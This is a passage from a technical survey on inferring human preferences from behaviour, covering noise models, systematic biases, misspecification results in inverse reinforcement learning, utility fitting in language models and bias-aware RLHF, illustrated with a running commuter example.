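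People clearly make assumptions like these, because they often agree about when someone else is being irrational. However, Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and others in which people changed their assessments after hearing an argument or seeing the questions in a different order. Asking the commuter whether the seventh morning was a mistake doesn't solve the problem, because her answer is also behaviour that the observer has to interpret. It may still be good evidence if the observer is willing to assume that she usually knows when she has made a mistake.

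Evidence about how a person reaches a decision could also help. In one of their examples, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and expect to win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and believe from his confident play that he has the better hand. Her call fits both explanations, but the procedure she used would distinguish them. If she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is high, she is after the money. If she estimates it from Bob's manner and calls when it is low, she wants Bob to win. With a human brain, the observer would first have to identify which activity represents the chance of winning, and that also requires interpretation.

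### Why uncertain decisions help

A third option is to allow only certain planners. Cassidy Laidlaw and Stuart Russell do this in *Uncertain decisions facilitate better preference learning*, for decisions with two options where one will turn out to be right. Their main example is a doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let q be the probability of a heart attack given what the doctor knows. Treating a healthy patient costs c and failing to treat a sick one costs 1 − c, so treatment has the lower expected cost when

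q(1 − c) ≥ (1 − q)c,

which simplifies to q ≥ c. This is the commuter's rule for taking the train, with q in place of p and c in place of m.

If every case is obvious, so that q is always 0 or 1, doctors with very different values make the same decisions and no method can recover c. Doubtful cases narrow it down. To estimate c to within ε, the observer needs at least one case slightly below the threshold and one slightly above it. Suppose a case falls within ε below c with a probability of at least ρε, and likewise above it. The probability that n cases all miss one of these intervals is at most exp(−nρε). To keep the total risk of missing either below δ, it is enough to observe

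n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (ρε)

decisions. If p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, then ρ = 1, and 74 mornings are enough to estimate the commuter's m to within 0.05 with 95 percent confidence. If values of p near her threshold are ten times rarer, she needs 738. Laidlaw and Russell also prove that no method can improve on this formula by more than a constant factor in every case.

The doctor doesn't have to be a perfect decision-maker for this method to work. She may look only at blood pressure and heart rate, and miss heart attacks that a full set of tests would have revealed. An observer who assumed she used every test might conclude that she cares too little about missed heart attacks. If the observer knows which measurements she uses, they can calculate q from those alone and apply the same formula.

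If the observer doesn't know which measurements the doctor uses, the required number of decisions grows roughly with 1/ε², so halving the error takes about four times as many. It must also be true that, as c changes, the doctor's rule doesn't suddenly become much more different from rules that use other measurements. Without such a condition, c may be impossible to identify. Even with unlimited data, knowing only that her decisions are close to the best possible isn't enough to identify c.

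These results don't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because Laidlaw and Russell assume that a right decision is better than a wrong one, which excludes the doctor who wants her patients to die. They also assume that the observer knows the true probabilities and that the doctor minimises expected cost among the rules she considers.

This method doesn't allow for random mistakes. It requires a threshold that fits every decision, but if the commuter relies on the posted p, her bus ride at 0.8 means that no threshold fits all her choices. Unless the weather or some other information explains that ride, the observer again needs a model of noise and its assumption about which choices were mistakes.

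## What goes wrong when the deviations are not random?

An observer who uses a noise model can treat an odd choice as a mistake, but also assumes that mistakes in opposite directions will eventually cancel out. If the commuter errs in the same direction every morning, her mistakes instead bias the estimate of her utility function.

### A precise estimate of the wrong number

Suppose the commuter's true m is 0.55 and she follows the logit formula with β = 10, but she overrates the chance of a delay. Whatever figure the company posts, she believes the true chance is a quarter higher, so she treats a 40 percent chance of delay as 50 percent. She therefore thinks that the train will run well with probability 1 − 1.25(1 − p), and the value of the bus minus her estimate of the train's value is

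0.55 − 1 + 1.25(1 − p) = 1.25(0.64 − p).

Multiplying by β gives

P(bus at p) = 1 / (1 + exp(−12.5(0.64 − p))).

Someone who believed the posted figures and had an m of 0.64 and a β of 12.5 would choose in exactly the same way. An observer who assumes that she believes the posted figures will infer those values, and so will also overestimate how carefully she chooses. The table shows the typical 95 percent confidence interval for m if p takes each value from 0.2 to 0.9 equally often. Its figures for eight mornings are rough.

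| Mornings observed | Random mistakes only | Random mistakes and overrated delays |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.35 to 0.75 | 0.46 to 0.82 |
| 80 | 0.49 to 0.61 | 0.58 to 0.70 |
| 800 | 0.53 to 0.57 | 0.62 to 0.66 |
| 8,000 | 0.544 to 0.556 | 0.634 to 0.646 |

The random part of the error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of mornings, but the bias stays at 0.09. After eight mornings, the observer's interval is still wide enough to include the true value, but after 80 it no longer is.

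No one can detect the problem from her choices between the bus and the train, because the wrong formula predicts them perfectly. Testing for one-sided deviations doesn't help either, because the estimate of m already includes the bias and the remaining slips occur as often in each direction as the formula predicts. The error does harm when someone uses m for another purpose. If p is 0.6, an adviser who relies on m will recommend the bus, although the train is better for her by 0.05.

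### Which wrong models are harmless?

Some wrong models still lead to the right reward function. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* identifies which ones, for an observer who has unlimited data and finds a reward function that would produce the observed policy if the assumed model were true. Its weaker standard of success requires the inferred reward function to have the same optimal policies as the true one, and its stricter standard requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

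| Model the observer assumes | Real behaviour that still gives the right optimal policies | Real behaviour that still gives the right ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimality | Only what the model assumes, with every optimal action taken | None, even if the model is correct |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any rule that gives every action some chance and the best actions the highest chance | Boltzmann rationality with any β |
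| Maximum causal entropy | A condition with no simple description | Maximum causal entropy with any weight on entropy |

The Boltzmann model is the most robust by the weaker standard. Suppose someone has a constant error rate, taking the better of two options 90 percent of the time however large the gap in value. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 10 will conclude that the better option is always ahead by (ln 9)/10, or about 0.22. The observer gets the size of the gap wrong but still identifies the better option. This requires a reward function flexible enough to match the observed choice frequencies in every state. A reward function with only the parameter m isn't flexible enough, so the theorem doesn't contradict the earlier finding that the error model can change the commuter's estimated m.

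The tolerance ends when a worse option becomes the most common choice in some state. At p = 0.6, the commuter takes the bus 62 percent of the time although the train is better. The same thing can happen when a decision-maker maximises causal entropy. In the earlier example with one path worth 2 and ten paths worth 1, the decision-maker heads for the ten paths 79 percent of the time, and an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that those ten are better.

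None of the three models guarantees even the right optimal policies if the observer has the wrong transition probabilities. A wrong discount factor causes the same problem, unless actions don't affect what happens next. The paper leaves open what happens when these numbers are only slightly wrong, but presumes that the inferred reward function would then lead to similar policies.

### How large can the error be?

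Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. They first replace each function with the smallest reward function that differs from it only by potential shaping and S′-redistribution, neither of which affects how it ranks policies. They then rescale both results to length 1 and take half the distance between them. The distance is 0 when the two functions rank all policies the same way and 1 when one function is the negative of the other.

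If the observer's discount factor or transition probabilities are even slightly wrong, no guarantee better than a distance of 0.5 is possible by this measure. That distance corresponds to a 60-degree angle between the two rescaled functions, treated as vectors. The result holds for all three standard models, and it matters in practice because published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely.

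The commuter's driving lessons show how a small error in the assumed discount factor can lead to the wrong advice. She values the lessons at −1 and the year with a licence at 2, so at her discount factor of 0.9, taking lessons is worth −1 + 0.9 × 2 = 0.8. An observer who assumes a factor of 0.89 could explain her behaviour by supposing that she values the lessons at 89.8 and the licence at −100, since 89.8 − 0.89 × 100 is also 0.8. But with her true discount factor, those values make taking lessons worth −0.2, so an adviser who used them would tell her not to take lessons.

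Skalse and Abate also consider an observer whose model is wrong in some unspecified way but always predicts a policy close to the real one. They prove that for any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, including Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy, no guarantee better than 1 is possible. This is because some people are almost indifferent. Two people who take the bus 50.1 and 49.9 percent of the time behave almost identically but have opposite preferences, so a tiny error in the model can reverse the inferred preference. The theorem concerns guarantees that hold for every possible reward function, and such a reversal is much less likely for someone with strong preferences.

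### When the damage stays proportionate

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion, but they begin with a worst case of their own, for continuous actions such as how far to turn a steering wheel. They describe the reward function by a list of parameters θ, and measure the difference between the assumed and the real policy by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. For any dataset, any assumed model and any limit on the divergence, however small, they can construct a decision-maker who stays within the limit but whose inferred parameters are badly wrong. The squared error is more than half the largest possible squared distance between two sets of parameters. Every observed action is the decision-maker's most likely one, so the error doesn't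 come from an unlucky sample.

Hong and colleagues give the example of a person who picks a number between 0 and 1. A high θ makes high numbers more rewarding, and a low θ makes low ones more rewarding. Suppose an observer sees a single pick close to 1 and infers that θ is high, unaware that when θ is below 0.001, the person's probability of picking a number within a tiny interval around the observed one is multiplied by a billion. If the interval is narrow enough, this quirk hardly changes the person's overall behaviour, yet it makes the observed pick strong evidence that θ is close to zero. Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice because the quirk has to occur exactly where the observed data fall.

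Their positive result adds a condition called strong log-concavity. It requires the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downwards as θ changes, by at least some amount c everywhere. In particular, if raising θ has made an action less popular, raising it further can't make the action popular again. Under this condition,

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × D

where D is the average KL divergence between the real and the assumed policy, under the true reward, in the states that the decision-maker visits. Because the bound applies to the squared error, halving D reduces the guaranteed error in θ itself by only about 30 percent.

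For two biases, Hong and colleagues also bound D. If the decision-maker has false beliefs about where actions lead, D is at most

2kR / (1 − γ)² × Δ

where k is the number of actions, R is the largest possible reward, and Δ is the largest error in those beliefs. A similar formula applies to people who give too little weight to the future. The damage is proportionate to the bias in both cases, but it isn't necessarily small, since 1/(1 − γ)² is 100 when γ is 0.9 and 10,000 when it is 0.99.

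The main bound can also be too loose to be useful. When one option is far better than the other, the commuter's choices barely depend on m, so c is only about 0.005. If the observer fixes β at 10, the theorem bounds the squared error from overrating delays at about 25. The actual squared error is about 0.008, and it can't exceed 1 because m lies between 0 and 1.

### Why the results don't conflict

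A tiny error in the discount factor can be ruinous or have a proportionately small effect, depending on what the observer already knows. If the observer knows that lessons are worth −1 to the commuter, the value of the licence is the only unknown, and assuming a discount factor of 0.89 instead of 0.9 raises its estimate from 2 to 2.02. The ruinous answer of 89.8 and −100 is possible only when both values are unknown.

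Hong and colleagues exclude this kind of freedom by assuming that a single θ fits the behaviour best. Their condition on c then covers people who are nearly indifferent. Skalse and Abate prove that an observer can tolerate small errors in the predicted policy if and only if very different reward functions always produce noticeably different policies. Strong log-concavity guarantees this for θ, because moving θ a distance d must change the policy by a KL divergence of at least (c/2)d². The two papers therefore agree on what makes inference robust, but Hong and colleagues assume it, while Skalse and Abate show that it fails when the reward function can take any form.

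They also measure error differently. Skalse and Abate object that the plain distance between two reward functions can be misleading. Doubling every reward moves a function far from the original but leaves its ranking of policies unchanged. A very small reward function is close to its negative, even though the two rank policies in opposite orders. They add that most real problems don't have a unique best-fitting reward function, and that it isn't clear when strong log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues acknowledge both limits and give a simple navigation problem in which log-concavity fails.

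In the experiments, the error in the inferred reward did shrink as the human model improved. In three small grid worlds, a simulated decision-maker could head for a distant goal or settle for a nearer reward, while avoiding lava. It moved in an unintended direction 30 percent of the time. Some decision-makers underestimated this risk and others undervalued the future. In both cases, a small divergence between the modeled and actual policies led to only a small error in the estimated value of the goal. The same pattern held in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the observer had to infer the location of the landing pad.

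Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing the game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The estimated location became more accurate as the observer's model moved from near-perfect play towards a policy trained to imitate these players. This is encouraging, but each experiment had only one unknown number, so a trade-off like the one between lessons and licence could not arise.

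Large biases can still make inferences much less accurate. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with known biases in randomly generated decision problems and in a driving task. Observers who assumed Boltzmann rationality made much worse inferences than observers who knew the true bias. In many cases, knowing the type of bias greatly improved the inferences, even if the observer had its strength wrong.

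### Christiano's argument

The theorems take the true reward function as given and describe how far from it the observer ends up. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano asks where a good enough model of human mistakes could come from. He imagines an observer with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer only has to find "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation" to what the person wants. Christiano calls this the easy goal inference problem and argues that it remains wide open.

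Christiano argues that an AI system that only needs to match an expert can predict what the expert would do and copy it, so better predictions make it a better imitator. But to do better than the expert, it has to know which parts of the expert's behaviour are mistakes. That information comes entirely from the model of error, which is why he calls this model "the main affair" rather than an afterthought.

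Such a model can't be learned just by predicting choices. The commuter who overrates delays and has an m of 0.55 behaves exactly like one who believes the posted figures and has an m of 0.64, so a system that scores models by how well they predict her choices will rate the two equally. Armstrong and Mindermann later proved a general version of this. Christiano also doubts that people can write the model by hand, because human decisions come from a tangle of evolved processes rather than from a rational agent with some noise added. He expects that describing how people fall short of rationality would be about as hard as describing all of human behaviour. Skalse and Abate agree that a full account of these failures would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology.

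Christiano still considers the approach a particularly promising angle on AI safety, and thinks simple error models are good enough in narrow areas such as driving from one place to another. His doubts are about tasks such as designing a city or running a company, where people's decisions have consequences far outside any simple model.

One reader replied that a system could protect people's ability to act for themselves whenever it was unsure what they wanted, even if this satisfied their preferences less well. This is sensible if the system knows it is unsure. But an observer with 8,000 mornings of data is confident that the commuter's m is between 0.634 and 0.646, so it would never apply the rule.

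A better reply is that the error model may not have to be perfect. If the results of Hong and colleagues extend to realistic problems, each improvement in the model will make the inferred goals more accurate. But this doesn't fully answer Christiano, because someone still has to judge whether a new model is an improvement. The researchers could judge this in the Lunar Lander experiments because they knew where the landing pad was.

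### Mistaken in other ways

Observers can also misjudge what people can do, what they know and what they are planning, as Steinhardt and Evans discussed in 2017. Someone who walks to a closed café may seem to have wanted a walk if the observer assumes they knew the opening hours. Someone who keeps forgetting their password may seem to enjoy resetting it. Sometimes it isn't clear what counts as a choice. If a pilot hits back at an attacker by reflex, the observer has to decide whether this reveals anything about the pilot's values.

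Their most detailed example is Alice, who has nine days to write a paper and leaves it until the last one. An observer tries to infer how much she cares about the paper, assuming that she behaves optimally apart from softmax noise of unknown strength. Without the noise, she would either write the paper on the first day or never write it, because waiting gains nothing. After six days of delay, the observer is very confident that finishing the paper is worth less to Alice than the effort. When she finally writes it, the observer attributes the whole sequence of choices to noise, and the estimate of how much she cares returns to roughly where it started. An observer who allows that Alice may give too much weight to immediate costs never becomes confident that she doesn't care.

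Long-term plans make such mistakes harder to detect. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring work to reach an important goal on day 100. An observer who thinks this person enjoys boring work will predict 99 percent of their actions correctly. An observer who understands the goal could predict all 100 correctly, but small errors about how the plan works could easily lead to more than one wrong prediction, in which case the observer who is wrong about the person's values would predict more accurately.

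Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that real behaviour has more detail, so understanding the goal should improve many small predictions. For example, a student who wants to pass an exam studies differently from one who likes reading. They call this objection reasonable but warn that similar expectations have failed before. Linguists had good reasons to think that sentences have a tree structure, yet for a long time the programs that best predicted the next word used only the preceding words and not this structure. This single example from another field shows that the objection can fail, but it doesn't establish that it usually does.

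The available data may also leave out the most informative part of a plan. A web company may record that someone reads course notes every day, but not that they passed the exam or got an internship as a result. Rohin Shah points out in an introduction to the essay that this difficulty would disappear if the observer had the person's complete policy, as in the easy goal inference problem. The difficulty Christiano describes would remain.

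### Language models as choosers

Researchers can separate random error from systematic error more cleanly in language models than in people. A language model scores every possible next word or symbol, and a program draws one at random using a softmax of the scores. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that this is the logit model, with the scores as utilities. A setting called temperature determines the amount of noise and equals 1/β. Researchers can read the scores if a model's internals are public, and otherwise can estimate them by asking the same question many times. Any inconsistency that remains after accounting for the random draw comes from the scores.

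Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, fitted utilities to the choices of 23 language models. They asked each model which of two states of the world it would prefer, drawing on 500 descriptions such as "You receive a pet parrot", and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They generally put each question ten times. Their random-utility model gives each outcome x a normally distributed utility with its own mean μ and variance σ², so that

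P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The more capable a model was, the better such utilities predicted its choices. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples of outcomes formed a preference cycle.

Some answers depended on the order of the options. Offered $3,000 or a car, OpenAI's GPT-4o always chose whichever came first, but it chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000 in either order. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the model expresses indifference by always answering "A", the first option, when it has to choose. They therefore ask every question in both orders and average the results, which turns such answers into a 50–50 split. With this averaging, the fitted utilities are considerably better at predicting choices that were not used to fit them.

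A simple bias towards the first option would produce the same pattern. Suppose this bias adds 3 to the score of whichever option comes first, and the model prefers the car by 1. At a temperature of 1, it chooses the car 98 percent of the time when the car is first and 12 percent when it is second. The average is 55 percent, compared with 73 percent without the bias. Averaging over the two orders still shows that the model prefers the car, but it makes a clear preference look almost like indifference. Since averaging should improve the fit under either explanation, the improvement doesn't show which is right.

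Buchanan and Foster found effects of this kind when they asked twelve language models to choose between investments. The models almost always avoided investments that were worse in every respect, and their rankings were almost perfectly transitive. But moving an option to a different position could change its score, and adding a third option that was clearly worse than one of the original two could change how strongly a model preferred one of those two to the other. Repeating the question wouldn't remove these effects, because they are the same every time.

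The wording of a question is also the same every time. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's utilities stayed highly correlated across seven languages, different option labels, typing errors and small changes of phrasing. However, a correlation doesn't change if all the differences between utilities shrink by the same factor, so it can't show whether the size of those differences is stable. Their most striking results depend on that size, such as their report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

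In the original experiments, the model compared statements such as "600 people of one group are saved" and "500 people of another group are saved". A critic objected that the model might be judging which piece of news is better, without assuming that the other group would die. The critic reran the experiments with the published code, then repeated them with each option stating what happens to both groups.

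| GPT-4o's implied exchange rate | Original wording | Both consequences stated |
|---|---|---|
| American lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |

The paper's first author replied that the questions were meant to compare pieces of news, and that the new wording describes different states of the world, so some change was to be expected. He agreed that the models don't have a single utility function, and said that letting them reason before answering also brought the exchange rates much closer to one. But if the original questions were about news, the answers are weak evidence of how a model would act when deciding whom to save.

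GPT-4o ranked the groups in the same order under both wordings, and only the strength of its preferences changed. Buchanan and Foster also found fairly stable rankings but unstable preference strengths in choices between investments. An exchange rate between lives depends on the strength of preferences as well as their ranking, so it is much less reliable than the order of the groups.

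## Can systematic deviations be modelled or learned along with the utility?

If an observer knows that the commuter overrates delays by a quarter, the observer can correct for her bias. Her choices fit an m of 0.64 on the assumption that she believes the posted figures, and the correction gives her true m, 1 − 1.25 × (1 − 0.64) = 0.55. But if the observer applies the same correction to a colleague who does believe the posted figures and whose true m is also 0.55, the estimate is 1 − 1.25 × (1 − 0.55), or about 0.44. This is further from the truth than the uncorrected 0.64 was for the commuter. A correction only helps if the observer is right about the bias, and methods for handling systematic deviations differ mainly in where this knowledge comes from.

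### Writing the bias into the model

The most direct method is to specify the possible biases in advance and infer their strength together with the utilities. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) does this for false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, and also includes softmax noise in the model.

Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. If k is 1 and each step is a day, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55. But $100 in 30 days is worth 3.23 and $110 in 31 days is worth 3.44. A person choosing 30 days ahead therefore plans to wait for the $110, then takes the $100 when the day comes. A naive planner doesn't foresee this change of mind, while a sophisticated one does.

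In the paper's main example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, which passes a donut shop, and eats at the donut shop instead. If she had wanted donuts all along, she would probably have gone to another branch of the shop that was closer to where she started. Beth has similar preferences but foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route to the café that avoids the shop.

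An example with invented numbers shows what an observer can learn from Alice's lapse. Suppose a donut is worth 10 to her when she eats it and −6 one step later, and the café meal is worth nothing at first and c one step later. The nearer donut shop is three steps away, the one on her route to the café is four, and the café is six. With k = 1, the nearer shop is worth 10/4 − 6/5 = 1.3 to her at the start and the café is worth c/8, so she heads for the café only if c is above 10.4. One step from the shop on her route, the donut is worth 10/2 − 6/3 = 3 and the café is worth c/5, so she gives in only if c is below 15. She does both, so the observer can conclude that the café meal is worth more to her in total (between 10.4 and 15) than the donut she ate (10 − 6 = 4).

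Evans and colleagues also tested their model on an agent who ate donuts on two trips and took the long route to the café on a third. The model assigned a probability of 0.59 to the agent preferring the café. A model without hyperbolic discounting inferred that the agent preferred donuts and treated the café visit as noise. When 50 people saw the same three trips, 54 percent thought the agent preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 percentage points, which doesn't rule out an even split.

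The other experiments give better evidence that people reason about biases. In one, 120 people learned that the agent knew which restaurants were open, and saw earlier trips to the café. They rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of Alice's route, and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's. Other participants, who didn't know what the agent knew, wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. The model's three highest-rated explanations were also the three that people gave most often.

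People's agreement with the model doesn't show that either is right about what someone wants, and Evans and colleagues call for better standards of comparison. Alice might like donuts and not know about the nearer shop, in which case an observer who assumes she knows every shop will get her preference backwards. The model can consider both explanations, but with so few choices the answer depends heavily on how probable each one was beforehand.

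The model also can't account for a bias that nobody has written into it. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who underestimates how long a paper will take, works late into the night and misses the deadline. An observer who knows only about hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing all night. An assistant that acted on this inference could delete the paper so that the student could write it again.

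### When a known bias helps

Because Alice has a weakness for donuts, the observer learned something from her choices that perfect planning would have hidden. A perfect planner would go straight to the café for any c comfortably above 4, so the observer would learn little about how much better the café was. *Human irrationality* finds that many biases can make choices more informative in this way if the observer knows the bias.

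One of its experiments simulated drivers with four possible reward functions, which differed in how much they valued speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whichever reward function they had, so an observer learned almost nothing about it from watching them. Some drivers who planned three or five steps ahead went off the road to overtake, but only if they valued speed enough. Watching a driver who planned three steps ahead removed about half of the observer's initial uncertainty about the reward function.

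In small, randomly generated decision problems, seven of the eight kinds of departure from perfect planning, including Boltzmann noise, improved inference at some strength. The exception was a bias in how people perceive gains and losses. The paper also proves that in some problems a perfect maximiser's policy reveals nothing about the reward function, while a Boltzmann-rational policy reveals it completely.

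The benefit disappears if the observer has the wrong model. When the simulated people had a systematic bias and the observer assumed Boltzmann rationality, the inferences were sometimes worse than the prior, so ignoring the choices would have been better. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward nearby because a larger one is too far away to notice. A Boltzmann observer concludes that the larger reward can't be much better. An observer who allowed for short-sightedness did better, even with the wrong formula for it. These simulations show how much a correct model of bias helps, but not how often researchers would have one.

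### Separating risk attitude from the task

Some behaviour looks biased only because the observer's model cannot represent it. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, consider a person who can take €50 for certain or a gamble that pays €150 or nothing. The person might take the safe €50 before earning anything but gamble after earning €1,000. This is the best policy if both results of the gamble are equally likely and utility is the square root of total money. Before the person has earned anything, the safe option has an expected utility of 7.1 and the gamble 6.1, but after they have earned €1,000, the safe option has 32.4 and the gamble 32.8.

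Standard IRL assumes that the best action depends only on the current state, so if the state doesn't include past earnings, it has to treat their effect on choices as noise. Lazzati and Metelli instead assume that the person maximises the expected value of U(total reward), where U is an increasing function that represents the person's attitude to risk. The reward function describes the task, and the observer has to know it in advance. They leave the harder problem of learning both functions for later work.

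Fifteen people from the researchers' laboratory said what they would do in a five-step problem with money as the reward. Ten of them chose differently in the same situation depending on how much they had already earned. This fits the new model better than the standard one, although the questions listed past earnings and may have prompted people to consider them.

Even with a known reward function, behaviour in one environment rarely determines U. Lazzati and Metelli prove that two versions of U can fit the same behaviour perfectly but imply different actions in a new environment. If nothing in the environment is random, U has no effect on behaviour and can't be inferred from it. Knowing the best policies for every possible set of probabilities and rewards would determine U exactly, but no one could collect that much data.

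If the assumed reward function is wrong, the error will carry over into U. Someone who turns down the gamble because they disapprove of gambling would seem to be afraid of losing money. An adviser might then steer them away from a risky investment they would have been happy to make.

### Learning how someone plans

Shah and colleagues tried to avoid choosing a list of biases by training a neural network to act as the planner. The network takes a map and a reward function as input and outputs the probability of each action. Once the network imitates a person well, the observer can search for the reward function that makes it reproduce that person's behaviour on a new map.

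Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone isn't enough to separate a planner from a reward function, so the method needs assumptions. The first is that the person plans in the same way on all similar maps. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, because people may use different rules of thumb for different tasks. The second is either that the person's true rewards are known for some maps or that the person is close to optimal. In the latter case, the network first learns to imitate a perfect planner and then adjusts to the person.

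The experiments tested the method on 12 simulated people, who moved around a 14 by 14 grid. Six made no random mistakes: a perfect planner, a naive hyperbolic discounter, a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a short-sighted planner, an overconfident planner and an underconfident planner. The other six planned in the same ways, but with Boltzmann noise. Each experiment used 8,000 demonstrations, and in the version with known rewards, the observer knew the true rewards for 7,000 of them. The table shows how much of the maximum reward a perfect planner would earn by following the inferred rewards.

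| Simulated person | Network assumes perfect planning | Network assumes Boltzmann noise | Network learns the planner, some rewards known | Network learns the planner, no rewards known | Exact calculation, assumes near-perfect planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect planner | 87% | 74% | 87% | 89% | 98% |
| Naive discounter | 86% | 74% | 91% | 88% | 96% |
| Naive discounter with noise | 53% | 77% | 99% | 76% | 48% |
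| Overconfident with noise | 7% | 84% | 79% | 86% | 9% |
| Average of all 12 | 67% | 80% | 90% | 86% | 72% |

Learning the planner worked better on average than assuming the wrong one. But Shah and colleagues conclude that the network's inaccurate planning outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. The last column supports this for simulated people without random noise, where an exact calculation that ignored their biases still earned between 88 and 99 percent. With noise, the exact calculation often failed badly, which is why the learned planners did better on average. The simulated biases may also have been too mild to matter much, because most of the people without noise still reached the best squares.

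The method had to assume that people are close to optimal. Without initial training on a perfect planner, acting on the inferred rewards earned only 3 percent of the maximum. Yet this version was the best at predicting what people would do on new maps with the same rewards. It predicted 72 percent of the perfect planner's actions, compared with 64 percent for the version with initial training. An analyst who chose between the two by predictive accuracy would therefore have picked the one whose inferred rewards were nearly useless.

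Knowing some of the true rewards avoids this problem. In a game, the rules specify them. For the commuter, though, the observer would need to know what she wanted on some mornings, which is the kind of information the method is supposed to provide.

### Deviations that persist

In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) assume only that a person's deviations are consistent over time, without naming specific biases. In their example, someone can walk to work by three routes and takes route A four days in a row, although route B is the shortest. An observer who knows that the person wants the shortest walk and assumes Boltzmann rationality still expects B on the fifth day, because under that model each day's noise is independent.

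Laidlaw and Dragan apply the softmax to whole policies. The probability that a person has policy π is

P(π) ∝ exp(βJ(π))

where J(π) is the policy's expected total reward. The person keeps the same policy, so each action is evidence about later ones. After four days on route A, the observer expects A again.

In Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together, the model predicted real players' actions far better than Boltzmann rationality did, and about as well as a model trained to imitate people using much more data from the same kitchen. It could adapt to a player within a single game of less than three minutes.

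These tests took the reward function as known, since the aim of the game is clear. Laidlaw and Dragan hope that the same model will also improve reward inference, and the commuter example shows why it might. Suppose the commuter faces p = 0.8 on ten mornings and always takes the bus. With β = 10, the probability of each bus ride is 18 percent if m is 0.65 and 82 percent if m is 0.95. If the ten rides are independent, together they multiply the odds in favour of 0.95 by about 3.3 million. If she chose only on the first morning, with those same probabilities, and then repeated that choice out of habit, they multiply the odds by only 4.5, because the other nine rides add no information.

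An observer who mistakes a habit for ten separate decisions will therefore become far too confident. Mistaking ten considered decisions for one habit makes the observer slow to accept that she prefers the bus. The model also assumes that people are probably close to optimal, and Laidlaw and Dragan warn that it may do badly when this assumption is false.

### Letting the noise vary

An observer who can't describe a bias may still know when it is likely to occur. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) replaces the single β with a function of the state, so the model can treat a person as more reliable in some situations than in others.

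*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) sets β separately for each comparison. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers how to score an answer, usually with the logit formula and a fixed β. A language model then learns to produce answers with high scores. If people prefer answers that reflect a cognitive bias, the language model learns the bias too.

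In this method, a second language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that the answer a person chose reflects a bias. The rationality parameter for that comparison is

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls. The judge looks at the chosen answer as well as the question, so a sensible answer to a misleading question keeps a high β.

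The main experiment used about 29,000 test cases covering 29 biases. The people's choices were simulated, usually with three biased choices for every unbiased one. The table shows how often the trained language model gave the unbiased answer to new questions.

| Biased choices for each unbiased one | β fixed at 1 | β set by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 83% |
| 3 | 2% | 68% |
| 5 | 2% | 54% |

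Before this training, the language model gave the unbiased answer 42 percent of the time. Other fixed values of β did no better than 1, and neither did random values. To see why, suppose people compare the same two answers four times and choose the biased one three times. Let β₁ be the value for the unbiased choice and β₂ the value for each biased choice. The reward model that best fits these choices scores the unbiased answer higher only if β₁ is more than three times β₂. A fixed β makes β₁ and β₂ equal, so the answer chosen more often always scores higher.

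The judge can therefore overrule most of the people, and the results depend on its accuracy. For the 21 biases it detected with more than 85 percent accuracy, the share of unbiased answers was more than 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed β. For the four biases it detected less than 55 percent of the time, the share was at most one point higher. A judge that guesses seems to do little harm, but one that consistently mistakes unbiased answers for biased ones could reverse a correct majority. The researchers guarded against this by checking the judge on 20 labelled examples of each bias and reversing its scores where necessary.

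These questions had answers that researchers could mark as unbiased. Many of the preferences people express in RLHF have no such answers, and Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism in letting a language model decide which choices to discount. Lowering β also throws information away, because an observer who understood the bias, as in Alice's case, could learn from a biased choice instead of giving it less weight.

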